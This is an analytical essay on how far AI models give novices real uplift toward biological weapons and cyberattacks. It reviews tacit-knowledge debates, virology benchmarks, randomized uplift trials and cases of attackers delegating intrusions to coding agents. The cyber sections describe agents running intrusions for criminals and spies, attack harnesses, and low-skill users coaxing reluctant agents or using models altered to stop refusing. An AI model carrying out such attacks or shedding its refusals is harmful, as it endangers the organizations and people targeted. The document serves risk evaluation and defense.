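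On this view, a model's answer is like any other written protocol. It may contain errors that a novice can't recognise, and even a correct answer doesn't give the novice the skill to carry it out or adapt it to a particular laboratory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that models may help experts diagnose problems, but expects that the experts will have to check the answers in the laboratory. She also objects that most assessments stop once an attacker has a dangerous organism, although making a weapon takes several more stages that require different skills.

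The Stepnogorsk story is good evidence that a fixed document can be insufficient even for trained people. It is weaker evidence about a model because a model, unlike a document, can respond to a failed attempt. The factory's staff needed visitors to do this, and a good model can do some of what the visitors did. It can't demonstrate a technique in person, or notice a bad habit that nobody has thought to mention or film. The Soviet programme was also trying to produce a reliable weapon in a factory, which is much harder than what a small group might attempt.

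### The case that words are enough

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that existing safety assessments are flawed because they rely on tacit knowledge, which they define as relevant technical knowledge that people can't easily articulate. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, explains that such knowledge is no longer tacit once somebody puts it into words. Brent and McKelvey therefore divide it into capabilities and ask which of them a model could describe. They identify "elements of success" that a model can put into words, including how to acquire materials and perform technical procedures.

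Researchers talked with three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about producing a known virus, and concluded that all three gave accurate guidance. Today's models are far more capable, so the accuracy of the guidance is no longer the main dispute. But the researchers judged the guidance without testing whether a novice could follow it.

Brent and McKelvey cite Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who built a bomb for his 2011 attacks, as evidence that an untrained person can succeed. Breivik had no scientific training and learned mostly from the internet. According to the commentary, his notes show that he did more than follow instructions, because he repeatedly had to solve unexpected problems and choose between methods. Brent and McKelvey argue that his work was more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

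This is a serious problem for the view that such work always requires an apprenticeship. But Breivik's work was chemical, and biology is difficult for reasons besides complexity. Olvera points out that one part per million of contamination is usually negligible in chemistry, while a single stray bacterium can multiply and overwhelm a culture within hours. Breivik is also a single case, chosen because he succeeded, so his example doesn't show how many people with similar plans gave up. He had no AI model, so the baseline should include what he achieved through persistence alone.

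Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects the narrow definition of tacit knowledge that this argument depends on. She accepts that people can put some of it into words, especially when they work side by side, but denies that the rest is just laboratory tips that nobody has written down yet. The dispute is therefore largely about how much tacit knowledge remains after a model has supplied everything that can be put into words. A definition can't settle that, and the answer probably differs between techniques.

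*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) raised another objection, which doesn't depend on tacit knowledge. It argued that information is only one link in the chain leading to an attack, and that the chatbots then available added little to what people could find on the internet. Its assessment of those chatbots is out of date, but its point about the chain still holds. Brent and McKelvey also criticise existing tests for overlooking how AI can help both novices and skilled people. They and their opponents largely agree on this, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also wants researchers to observe what people manage to do with the tools.

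### Three physicists and a public library

In 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, which designed American nuclear weapons, began testing whether a country without access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon too. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025) describe this Nth Country Experiment. The laboratory chose two young physicists with recent doctorates, and a third joined them the following year. They worked from public literature and could use the laboratory's computers. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give anything away through facial expressions.

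The physicists took about three years to produce their design. They had chosen the harder of two known types of bomb because it was a more interesting problem. Their report was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the experiment's report, told them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", and one of them recalled that it would have been roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

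The result counts against the strongest version of the tacit knowledge argument, since the rules kept the physicists away from the people who were supposed to have that knowledge. But the physicists had advantages over the scientists at Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they had twenty years of published research on explosives and nuclear physics, which included some of what the wartime scientists had learned by trial and error.

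But the physicists already had a great deal of skill. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they couldn't. These three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and the laboratory selected such people for their ability to do independent research. They could decide what to calculate and could tell when an answer was implausible. The library supplied facts and some written methods, but the experiment didn't test whether someone without that judgement could have used them.

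The experiment also produced only a design. Building the bomb would have required a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, with several hundred staff and about $10 million a year to run them. According to the Nuclear Museum, two reviewers disagreed with some of the design's calculations, though censors removed much of what they wrote. The experiment is therefore good evidence that excellent physicists can use text in place of experienced colleagues for design work, but it provides little evidence about manual skill or organisation.

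### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly failed in its attempts to make and use biological weapons, although by Olvera's account it had about $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, the toxin it sprayed around Tokyo in 1990 was harmless, and the anthrax it released over a neighbourhood in 1993 hurt no one, though residents complained of the smell. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) concluded from these failures that biological weapons may be far harder for terrorists to make than many people had claimed.

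The cult did better with chemical weapons than with biological ones, and attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent in 1995. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) examines both programmes, drawing on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. When the study came out, Richard Danzig explained the difference by saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The comparison is useful because the two programmes shared an organisation, its money and its need for secrecy. However, different people ran them, and differences in their ability may also have affected the results.

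A lack of manual skill can't explain all of the biological failures, however. Olvera says that the cult started with a harmless strain of anthrax and didn't check this before working for months on later stages. A capable model could presumably have warned the cult about some of these mistakes of fact and judgement. Other problems arose in preparing and spreading the material, where practical experience would have mattered more. The case therefore supports the sceptics' claim that money and qualifications aren't enough, but not the stronger claim that none of the missing expertise could have been put into words.

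Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, adds that repeated failures didn't discourage the cult. Help with diagnosing failures is more important when an attacker keeps trying, because they have many chances to use it. Olvera's reader called the cult's record "freakish incompetence" that might not recur. With so few known groups, it is hard to tell whether Aum was unusually bad at this work or typical of people who attempt it in secret.

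### The Virology Capabilities Test

Brent and McKelvey judged their models' guidance themselves. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025 by SecureBio and the non-profit Center for AI Safety, measures practical help more systematically. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions, many of which include images. The questions often came from problems the virologists had met in their own experiments, and the developers designed them to be hard to answer with a web search.

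Each question lists several statements, and a correct response must include every true one and no false ones. The score is

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ],

where N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of true statements in question i and Ŝᵢ is the set that the person or model selected. The expression 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ] equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise, so there is no credit for a nearly correct response.

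*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access scored 22.1 per cent on average on questions in their own specialities that they hadn't written or reviewed. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent. On the questions that each expert had answered, GPT-4o outscored 53 per cent of the experts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 75 per cent and o3 about 95 per cent.

The scoring rule makes the difference look larger than it would if each statement counted separately. Suppose a question has five statements, each judged independently. Someone who judges 74 per cent of statements correctly would get the whole question right 22 per cent of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22), and someone who judges 85 per cent correctly would get it right 44 per cent of the time. That is still a substantial advantage, because one wrong belief can ruin an experiment, but it doesn't mean that o3 knew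 twice as much as a virologist.

Scores rose quickly and have continued to rise. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that the best score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled between the models of November 2022 and those of April 2025. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, according to notes on its system card headed *Section 2*. A similar test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, has 200 text-only questions about routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American company Reflection reports that its open-weight model Beam scored 48.5 per cent on this test, eighth among 13 open models. All 13 beat the human expert reference score of 33 per cent, so anyone can now download a model that answers such questions better than a typical specialist.

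The expert baseline suggests that the test doesn't measure everything a virologist can do. The virologists got nearly four out of five questions wrong in their own specialities, yet they do this work for a living, so they must have other abilities, such as noticing a problem early, trying a remedy and learning from the result. AI Frontiers treats the test score as a full measure of their skills when it argues that models could spread the skills of a few hundred leading virologists to hundreds of millions of people, raising the risk of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude.

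A written test of practical knowledge can't measure those abilities, because each question describes what went wrong and includes the right answer among the options, and nobody has to carry out the remedy. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* likewise warns that scores on the molecular biology test don't establish whether a model can complete laboratory work or improve a user's performance. SecureBio's own *2025 in Review* calls it "an open question" how such scores translate into real-world risk. Only trials in which novices work in a laboratory can measure whether good answers lead to better results.

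### Saying which skills the attacker has

Since a model can supply some parts of expertise and not others, an evaluator who assumes that "the attacker has the skill" needs to say which parts that covers. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a task requires the right facts, a correct diagnosis and adequate manual skill, and a novice has a 20 per cent chance of managing each of the first two and a 10 per cent chance of managing the manual work. A model raises the chances for facts and diagnosis to 90 per cent but doesn't help with the manual work. If the three are independent, multiplying them gives the novice's chance of success:

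| What the evaluator assumes the attacker already has | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4% | 8.1% |
| Manual skill | 4% | 81% |
| Facts and diagnosis | 10% | 10% |

An evaluator who assumes the attacker has manual skill correctly finds a twentyfold increase in the chance of success, but overstates the chance itself tenfold. One who assumes the attacker already knows the facts and can diagnose failures will wrongly conclude that the model is useless, because those are the things it supplies. Real skills are less independent than this, since people often diagnose a failure by what they see and feel while doing the work, but the errors would usually be in the same direction.

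The skill assumption is therefore most misleading when it covers parts of expertise that the model under test can provide. An evaluator testing a chatbot could reasonably assume that the attacker has manual skill, materials and money, to find out how much harm might follow if those barriers failed. But the attacker should start without the ability to diagnose a failed experiment, which the chatbot might supply, and the evaluator should report separately how many people are likely to have the manual skill. For an agent that controls a laboratory robot, the evaluator should measure manual skill too.

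## Trials comparing novices with and without a model

In two trials published in February 2026, AI models helped novices much more with biology tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. The reasons for this difference help show when an evaluator can treat a novice with a model as a skilled attacker.

### How the trials work

Researchers usually assign participants at random to two groups. Both can use the internet, but only one can also use AI models. The other is the control group. Random assignment tends to divide talent, patience and experience evenly, so if the group with models does much better, the models are probably the reason. Keeping the control group free of AI takes some effort now that search engines display AI-written summaries.

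Researchers cannot ask people to make a weapon, so trials use a substitute task. Participants may do laboratory work with harmless materials, answer questions on a computer, or write an attack plan that nobody will carry out. Laboratory work is the most realistic, but it is slow and expensive, and it usually leaves out finding equipment and materials.

Researchers also need to define success before they see the results, so they can't pick whichever measure suits them. A strict definition is closer to what an attacker needs, but if very few participants meet it, even a large effect is hard to distinguish from chance.

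Early trials found little evidence that models helped. In 2024, RAND published a study that randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, note that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 64 per cent of the time. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and 15 teams were too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

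OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 the same year had 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 was less reassuring. It had only 8 to 10 people in each group, but those with the model did about 2.5 times as well as those without it.

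### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people who worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. A novice in this study had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but could still have some background in biology. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences.

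Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. The researchers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. One group of 77 could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models beforehand, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

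The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five people completed the sequence with the internet alone and four with models.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
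| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| **Core sequence of three tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79 (0.24–2.62)** |

(Hong and colleagues give the percentages for growing cells and for the core sequence. The others follow from the differences and ratios they report.)

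None of these differences is statistically significant, but the intervals are wide. If 6.6 per cent of novices can complete the core sequence with the internet alone, the data are compatible with anything from under 2 per cent to about 17 per cent completing it with a model. The researchers had planned for far more successes, 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the sequence. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 people with outstanding forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, who also overestimated both rates, predicting 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them.

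Hong and colleagues therefore combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that having models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that models help at all is 85.5 per cent. Because the interval ends at 2.62, a threefold or fourfold improvement is unlikely for these models and these users.

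Participants with models also got further before they failed. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the model group completed the step. These results overlap, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. The model group also learned to grow cells about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 per cent of those with models succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5 per cent of the others, a significant difference. An attacker with more time might turn this early progress into a finished product, but the eight-week trial was too short to test that.

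The models were least useful for assembling DNA, because they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with access to the models ordered materials sooner than the control group but were no quicker to order the right ones.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The model group could divide its votes among several models, so this doesn't show that YouTube helped more than all of them together. It plausibly did, though, for skills such as judging whether cells look healthy, which are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. During the trial, people with models became less confident that the models were helping, while people without them became more confident that models would have helped.

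The control group's success at growing cells is also evidence about tacit knowledge. Biologists usually learn this skill from a mentor, but more than half of the group learned it using only the internet and repeated attempts.

### Biology on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when the work took place entirely on a computer. (This is a different Zhang from the one who proposed the six attacker attributes.) The study's 57 novices had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 could program, and most did a single longer task, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

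Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure seems to be a ratio of odds, meaning right answers per wrong answer, because the share of correct answers rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without models and 27.7 per cent with them, while experts limited to the internet scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

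Models gave no benefit on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology problem for which the researchers gave every participant the paper describing the method. Participants without models scored slightly higher, at 58.2 per cent against 53.4. Much of a model's benefit may therefore come from finding the right source, but this evidence is only suggestive because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task.

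Novices often got less help from the models than the models could provide. On a test of routine molecular biology, novices using models scored 25.3 per cent, while the models alone scored 49.2 per cent. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. Participants were poor judges of when to defer. Even when those with models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time.

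The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. But a few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online, so the novices themselves may have contributed less than the 6.7-point difference.

### Similar models, different results

Both studies gave participants OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the models explain little of the difference between the results. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different designs, and here the ratio of 4.16 is for test questions while the ratio of 1.42 is for laboratory tasks, but the differences in design are still informative.

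Participants could complete most of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues set by giving a correct answer. In the laboratory, participants who received correct advice still had to carry it out by hand, and to complete the core sequence they had to succeed at three tasks in a row.

Participants in the computer-based tests also needed less skill at eliciting help from the models, because experts had already put the relevant details into the questions. Some participants in the computer-based study also had experience of testing models or writing prompts. In the laboratory, by contrast, participants had to describe their own problems. A photograph can help, but 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded one. Heavier users of the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, which suggests that the quality of their questions mattered more than the number.

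Time probably mattered too, although its effect is harder to judge. The laboratory participants had 156 hours and unlimited attempts, so those without models had a chance to catch up by trial and error. On the computer-based tasks, the scores of people without models hardly improved with time, so a longer study might not have closed that gap.

### Later trials of attack planning

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, published a far larger trial of an unreleased model, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had only a search engine and a second had the model. A third planned with a search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model the next day. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

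An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. Amazon then added safeguards for the radiological risks, and when it repeated the test, the model no longer produced a material improvement.

The specialists judged that 69 per cent of the chemical plans written with the model contained expert-level instruction, yet the model produced no material uplift in that field. So "expert-level assistance", a phrase used in California's SB 53, can make little difference to novices, either because they can find equally good advice elsewhere or because they can't use it.

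Nobody in the trial revised a plan without the model, so some of the change in the revised plans may be due to four more hours of work.

Amazon's choice of participants also relied on assumptions about skill. Except in the nuclear part, each person had passed at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field. Gupta and colleagues left out complete beginners because they thought such people couldn't act on a model's instructions, but a trial could have tested that. They left out more skilled people partly because they again assumed that such people could already plan or carry out an attack, and partly because they worried that including them would exaggerate the model's effect. But random assignment would put equally skilled people in the control group, so their existing ability would not inflate the measured effect.

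Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026 describes a much smaller trial. Twenty people with no scientific education had five hours to plan how to recreate a historic pandemic virus, using either Reflection's Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. However, 17 of the 20 scored zero, and one person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85 per cent of the Kimi K3 group's total.

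Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't establish this, because it had no internet-only group and only ten people in each group. The average is also a poor measure of the danger, because if one novice in ten can get much further than the rest, that person matters more than the nine who make no progress.

Refusals may also explain part of the difference. Beam scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 on virology questions (52 per cent against 50.5), but it refuses dangerous requests far more often. A novice using a copy of Beam altered to stop refusing might therefore get more help than the trial suggests.

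### Whether a novice with a model counts as skilled

About 95 per cent of novices using mid-2025 models failed to complete the core sequence of laboratory work, even though the researchers had simplified the work and provided the laboratory. An evaluator who assumed that these novices had the necessary skill would have greatly overestimated how many could succeed. The trial was too small to rule out that the models doubled the success rate, so it would also be a mistake to assume that they added nothing.

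In computer-based work, the models supplied much of the skill. An evaluation that assumed novices already had that skill would have missed most of the rise from 5 to 17 per cent. For these tasks, an evaluator who wants a cautious estimate can use the score of the model working alone. That score would overstate what the participants achieved in 2025, but novices may learn to use models better or may hand the whole task to an agent.

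The recent trials provide almost no evidence about attackers who already have some expertise. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the models' effect on participants' ability to grow cells, but this was a weak test because all the participants had very little experience. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, based on work on the same trial, recommends that researchers start piloting trials with experts now.

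### How quickly the results go out of date

OpenAI released GPT-5 during the laboratory trial, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, newer models had replaced the ones most participants had used. On a test about human pathogens, the models in the computer-based study averaged 41.1 per cent without human help. On a 2026 version of that test, Beam scored 61 per cent and four other open models scored at least 60.

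Models have improved in some areas where they had given novices bad advice. Wrong DNA sequences, for example, held back many participants in the laboratory. When Reflection tested 13 open models on a related design task in 2026, 11 of them solved all ten problems at least once in three attempts. The checks took place on a computer, so they don't show that a novice could now do the physical work, but bad advice is probably a smaller obstacle than it was.

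A finding that a model doesn't help goes out of date sooner than a finding that it does. Novices who succeed with one model will probably succeed with a better one, unless its developer adds safeguards, but if they fail, the next model may give them the help they lacked. GovAI would like a new trial about every six months, independent of companies' release schedules. The laboratory trial took nearly eight months from its first session to publication, so even if trials were run that often, each result would describe models that developers had already replaced.

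## Cyberattacks in which the model does the skilled work

The novices in the laboratory trial had to carry out the models' advice by hand, but in a cyberattack an AI agent can run the commands itself. In 2025 and 2026, spies and criminals began handing much of their work to agents, and some of the criminals appear to have had very little skill.

### Assistance and delegation

A model can assist an attacker by explaining a technique or writing code. The attacker still decides what to try, runs the code and works out why it fails when it does. An attacker can also delegate the work by giving an agent a target and a goal. The agent chooses the steps, carries them out and reacts to the results. Someone after the payroll records in the earlier example could ask a chatbot how firms usually store such files, or tell an agent to get them.

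A person's own skill matters less when they delegate an attack to a model than when the model only assists them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack takes ten steps and a model chooses the right action at each step 95 per cent of the time. A novice carries out 80 per cent of steps correctly and a professional 99 per cent. If the model advises and the person acts, the novice's chance of success is (0.95 × 0.80)¹⁰, or about 6 per cent, and the professional's is (0.95 × 0.99)¹⁰, or about 54 per cent. If both delegate to an agent that carries out its choices without error, each has a chance of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

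When the model does the skilled work, the assumption that attackers have the skill they need becomes true even of a novice. In practice, a professional would still have an advantage, because they would notice and correct some of the agent's mistakes.

Most real attacks fall between the two. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, contrast two campaigns that Anthropic investigated. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used a coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. The agent did much of the technical work, but the criminal remained heavily involved in directing it. In the second campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to spy on government agencies and companies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work,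 and according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), it needed human input at only a few key moments.

The spies' success with delegation is weak evidence about novices, because the spies had built the software that let Claude run an attack from one stage to the next. A better example is an attacker who breached 14 companies with Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Security researchers at OALABS recovered the attacker's files, including full logs of the agents' sessions. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used vague low skill prompts in Claude and Codex* reports that the attacker's instructions were often vague, and that Claude filled in the rest by looking for flaws, writing code to exploit them and collecting the data. The researchers concluded that the agent supplied much of the technical execution "that the attacker appeared to lack".

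This attacker still needed some skill at getting the agent to cooperate, because it often did not readily help. The attacker also needed access to an agent and got it by copying other people's installations, as Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* explains. OALABS found no evidence that the attacker made money from the stolen data.

### A year of banned accounts

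Individual cases can't show how common delegation is. The largest public collection of cases comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because the company knew enough about what the users had done to classify it. The study matched each user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques.

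They also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional cyber risk formulas instead multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any one of them is zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack fails if any of the three is missing.

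Guru and colleagues add scores instead of multiplying them because they want to identify the cases that deserve defenders' attention, and multiplying would hide some of them. They imagine an inexperienced user who is playing with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The user has no malicious intent, so the product would be zero, even though the model has given a beginner a dangerous program. A sum still counts the model's contribution. However, the sum doesn't predict success, so nobody can use it as the success rate in a calculation of marginal risk.

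The score includes the user's technical sophistication. Guru and colleagues separated that component from the rest of the score and found a correlation of only 0.28 between the two, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in sophistication account for roughly 8 per cent of the variation in the other components.

The number of techniques was an equally poor guide to skill. The median user applied Claude to 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues say that range might have suggested a mature, well-funded operation five years earlier. The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. The espionage group used 30 and received the maximum risk score of 100, but several low-risk users used more than 30.

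The model replacing users' own skill could explain these figures, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic had to judge users' skill from the outside, and someone who delegates to a capable agent may look more skilled than they are. The sample probably also leaves out many of the least skilled users, who made no progress, and many of the most skilled, who avoided detection. Leaving out both extremes tends to weaken a correlation.

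Guru and colleagues rated 33 per cent of users as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56 per cent in the second. They attribute the rise partly to users with low or moderate skill who had begun using models during live attacks, not just to prepare for them. They acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed. Because the figure counts everyone above a cut-off, a modest rise in many users' scores could have produced a large jump.

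By March 2026, few of the users in this sample had delegated a whole attack to the model. Four-fifths of the 832 users had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but mostly to write malicious software, which 560 users did. Only 54 users, or 6.5 per cent, had the model help them move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, a step that requires an attacker to react to an unfamiliar system. These users had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group.

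The sample also comes from one company, which devised the scoring and applied it to its own customers. It omits people who attack with open-weight models, and it doesn't cover the strongest models, because Guru and colleagues studied misuse of models that anyone could use at the time. They describe Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then withholding from the wider public, as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws.

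### Free tools for delegating an attack

The kind of software that the espionage group had to build for itself is now free. This software, called a harness, connects a model to hacking tools and keeps the model working toward a goal. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026), published by Axios, describes two popular harnesses, Artex and Cairn. The user enters a target and an objective. Agents then make plans, look for flaws and test possible ways in, sharing what they find and changing tactics when something fails.

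The FBI warned in November 2026 that some attacks with Artex had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. One group tracked by the security company CrowdStrike used Artex to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days.

An expert writes a harness once and anyone can use it afterwards, as with the published scripts that smartcard certifiers worry about. A harness is also as hard to withdraw as those scripts. Artex's original author may have taken it down, but Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still distributing it (*‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*).

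Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told ABC News, for *What is ARTEX* (2026), that these tools have "outsourced" capability, so that "now you only need the intent to be successful". A case in Google's September 2026 threat report seems to support him. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, attackers used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials. It took less than six hours, and the agents dealt with technical problems as they arose. But organised groups carried out many of the attacks that security companies have described.

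SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* reports that the attackers in that case were a group called TeamPCP, which has also written its own malicious software and repeatedly compromised the services that programmers use to share code. AI let a small group of competent criminals work on the scale of a much larger one. That is a serious change, but it is evidence that AI makes experts more productive and doesn't show that a beginner could have written the instructions.

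Better evidence about beginners comes from criminals who forgot to secure their own copies of Cairn, which let researchers at the consulting firm NorForge read what they had typed. Their instructions included "fetch credit cards" and "fetch crypto". *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) reports that such instructions were sometimes enough for a successful break-in. Cairn failed against about 90 per cent of targets, and when it succeeded, it mostly exploited elementary security mistakes, such as websites that let strangers upload harmful files. An attempt cost $4.17 on average, or about $50 per successful break-in.

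The researchers found these people through their carelessness, so they may be less skilled than most users of such tools. Their attacks still show that someone with almost no domain skill can break into real organisations. A novice using Cairn had enough skill to exploit a badly protected website, but apparently not much more. An evaluator who treats this person as a skilled attacker should therefore specify which targets the person is skilled enough to attack.

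### Designs that already assumed a skilled attacker

A company that designed its systems to withstand skilled attackers doesn't need a new approach to security, because a login system that can stop a professional can also stop a novice whose agent is as good as that professional. Meyers told ABC News that tools like Artex exploit kinds of weakness that have long been familiar, so "we know how to defend against this stuff".

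Such designs may still need a larger margin of safety, because no defence is perfect and attempts take little effort when a model does the work. Suppose each attempt on a system has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. With n attempts a year, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 1 per cent for ten attempts and 63 per cent for a thousand, even if the attackers are no more skilled.

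Meyers's reassurance also applies only to known kinds of flaw. Models such as Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra can find and exploit flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, a task for which RAND gave amateurs its lowest feasibility score. If amateurs can delegate this task to these or later models, owners will have to plan for attacks through flaws that nobody has patched yet, planning that many small organisations have left to governments and banks.

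### Priorities that relied on skilled attackers being few

Sanabria uses the 2016 breach of Uber to explain why most companies with poor security went unharmed. Two criminals had a list of leaked credentials and hired a programmer to write a script that tested which ones opened companies' private code on GitHub. More than 100,000 worked. The pair ranked the companies by the popularity of their websites and found Uber at the top. They used Uber's credentials and only one other set before their arrest, so over 99.99 per cent of the working credentials went unused.

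These criminals had already bought the skill they needed, but they lacked the time to exploit what they had found. An analyst who assumed that every attacker was skilled would have correctly judged all those companies vulnerable, but would not have known how few of them the pair would attack.

Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that AI is rapidly changing the gap between what people are skilled enough to do and what they are able to do. One reader strongly disagreed, saying the problem was scale rather than skill. The Uber case supports the reader's view, while the case of the people who typed "fetch crypto" supports the essay's. When attackers delegate the work, one agent can supply both the skill and the working hours.

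Delegation can therefore raise all three quantities in the formula for successful attacks, n × r × p, because more people can attack, each can make more attempts, and a novice's attempts succeed more often.

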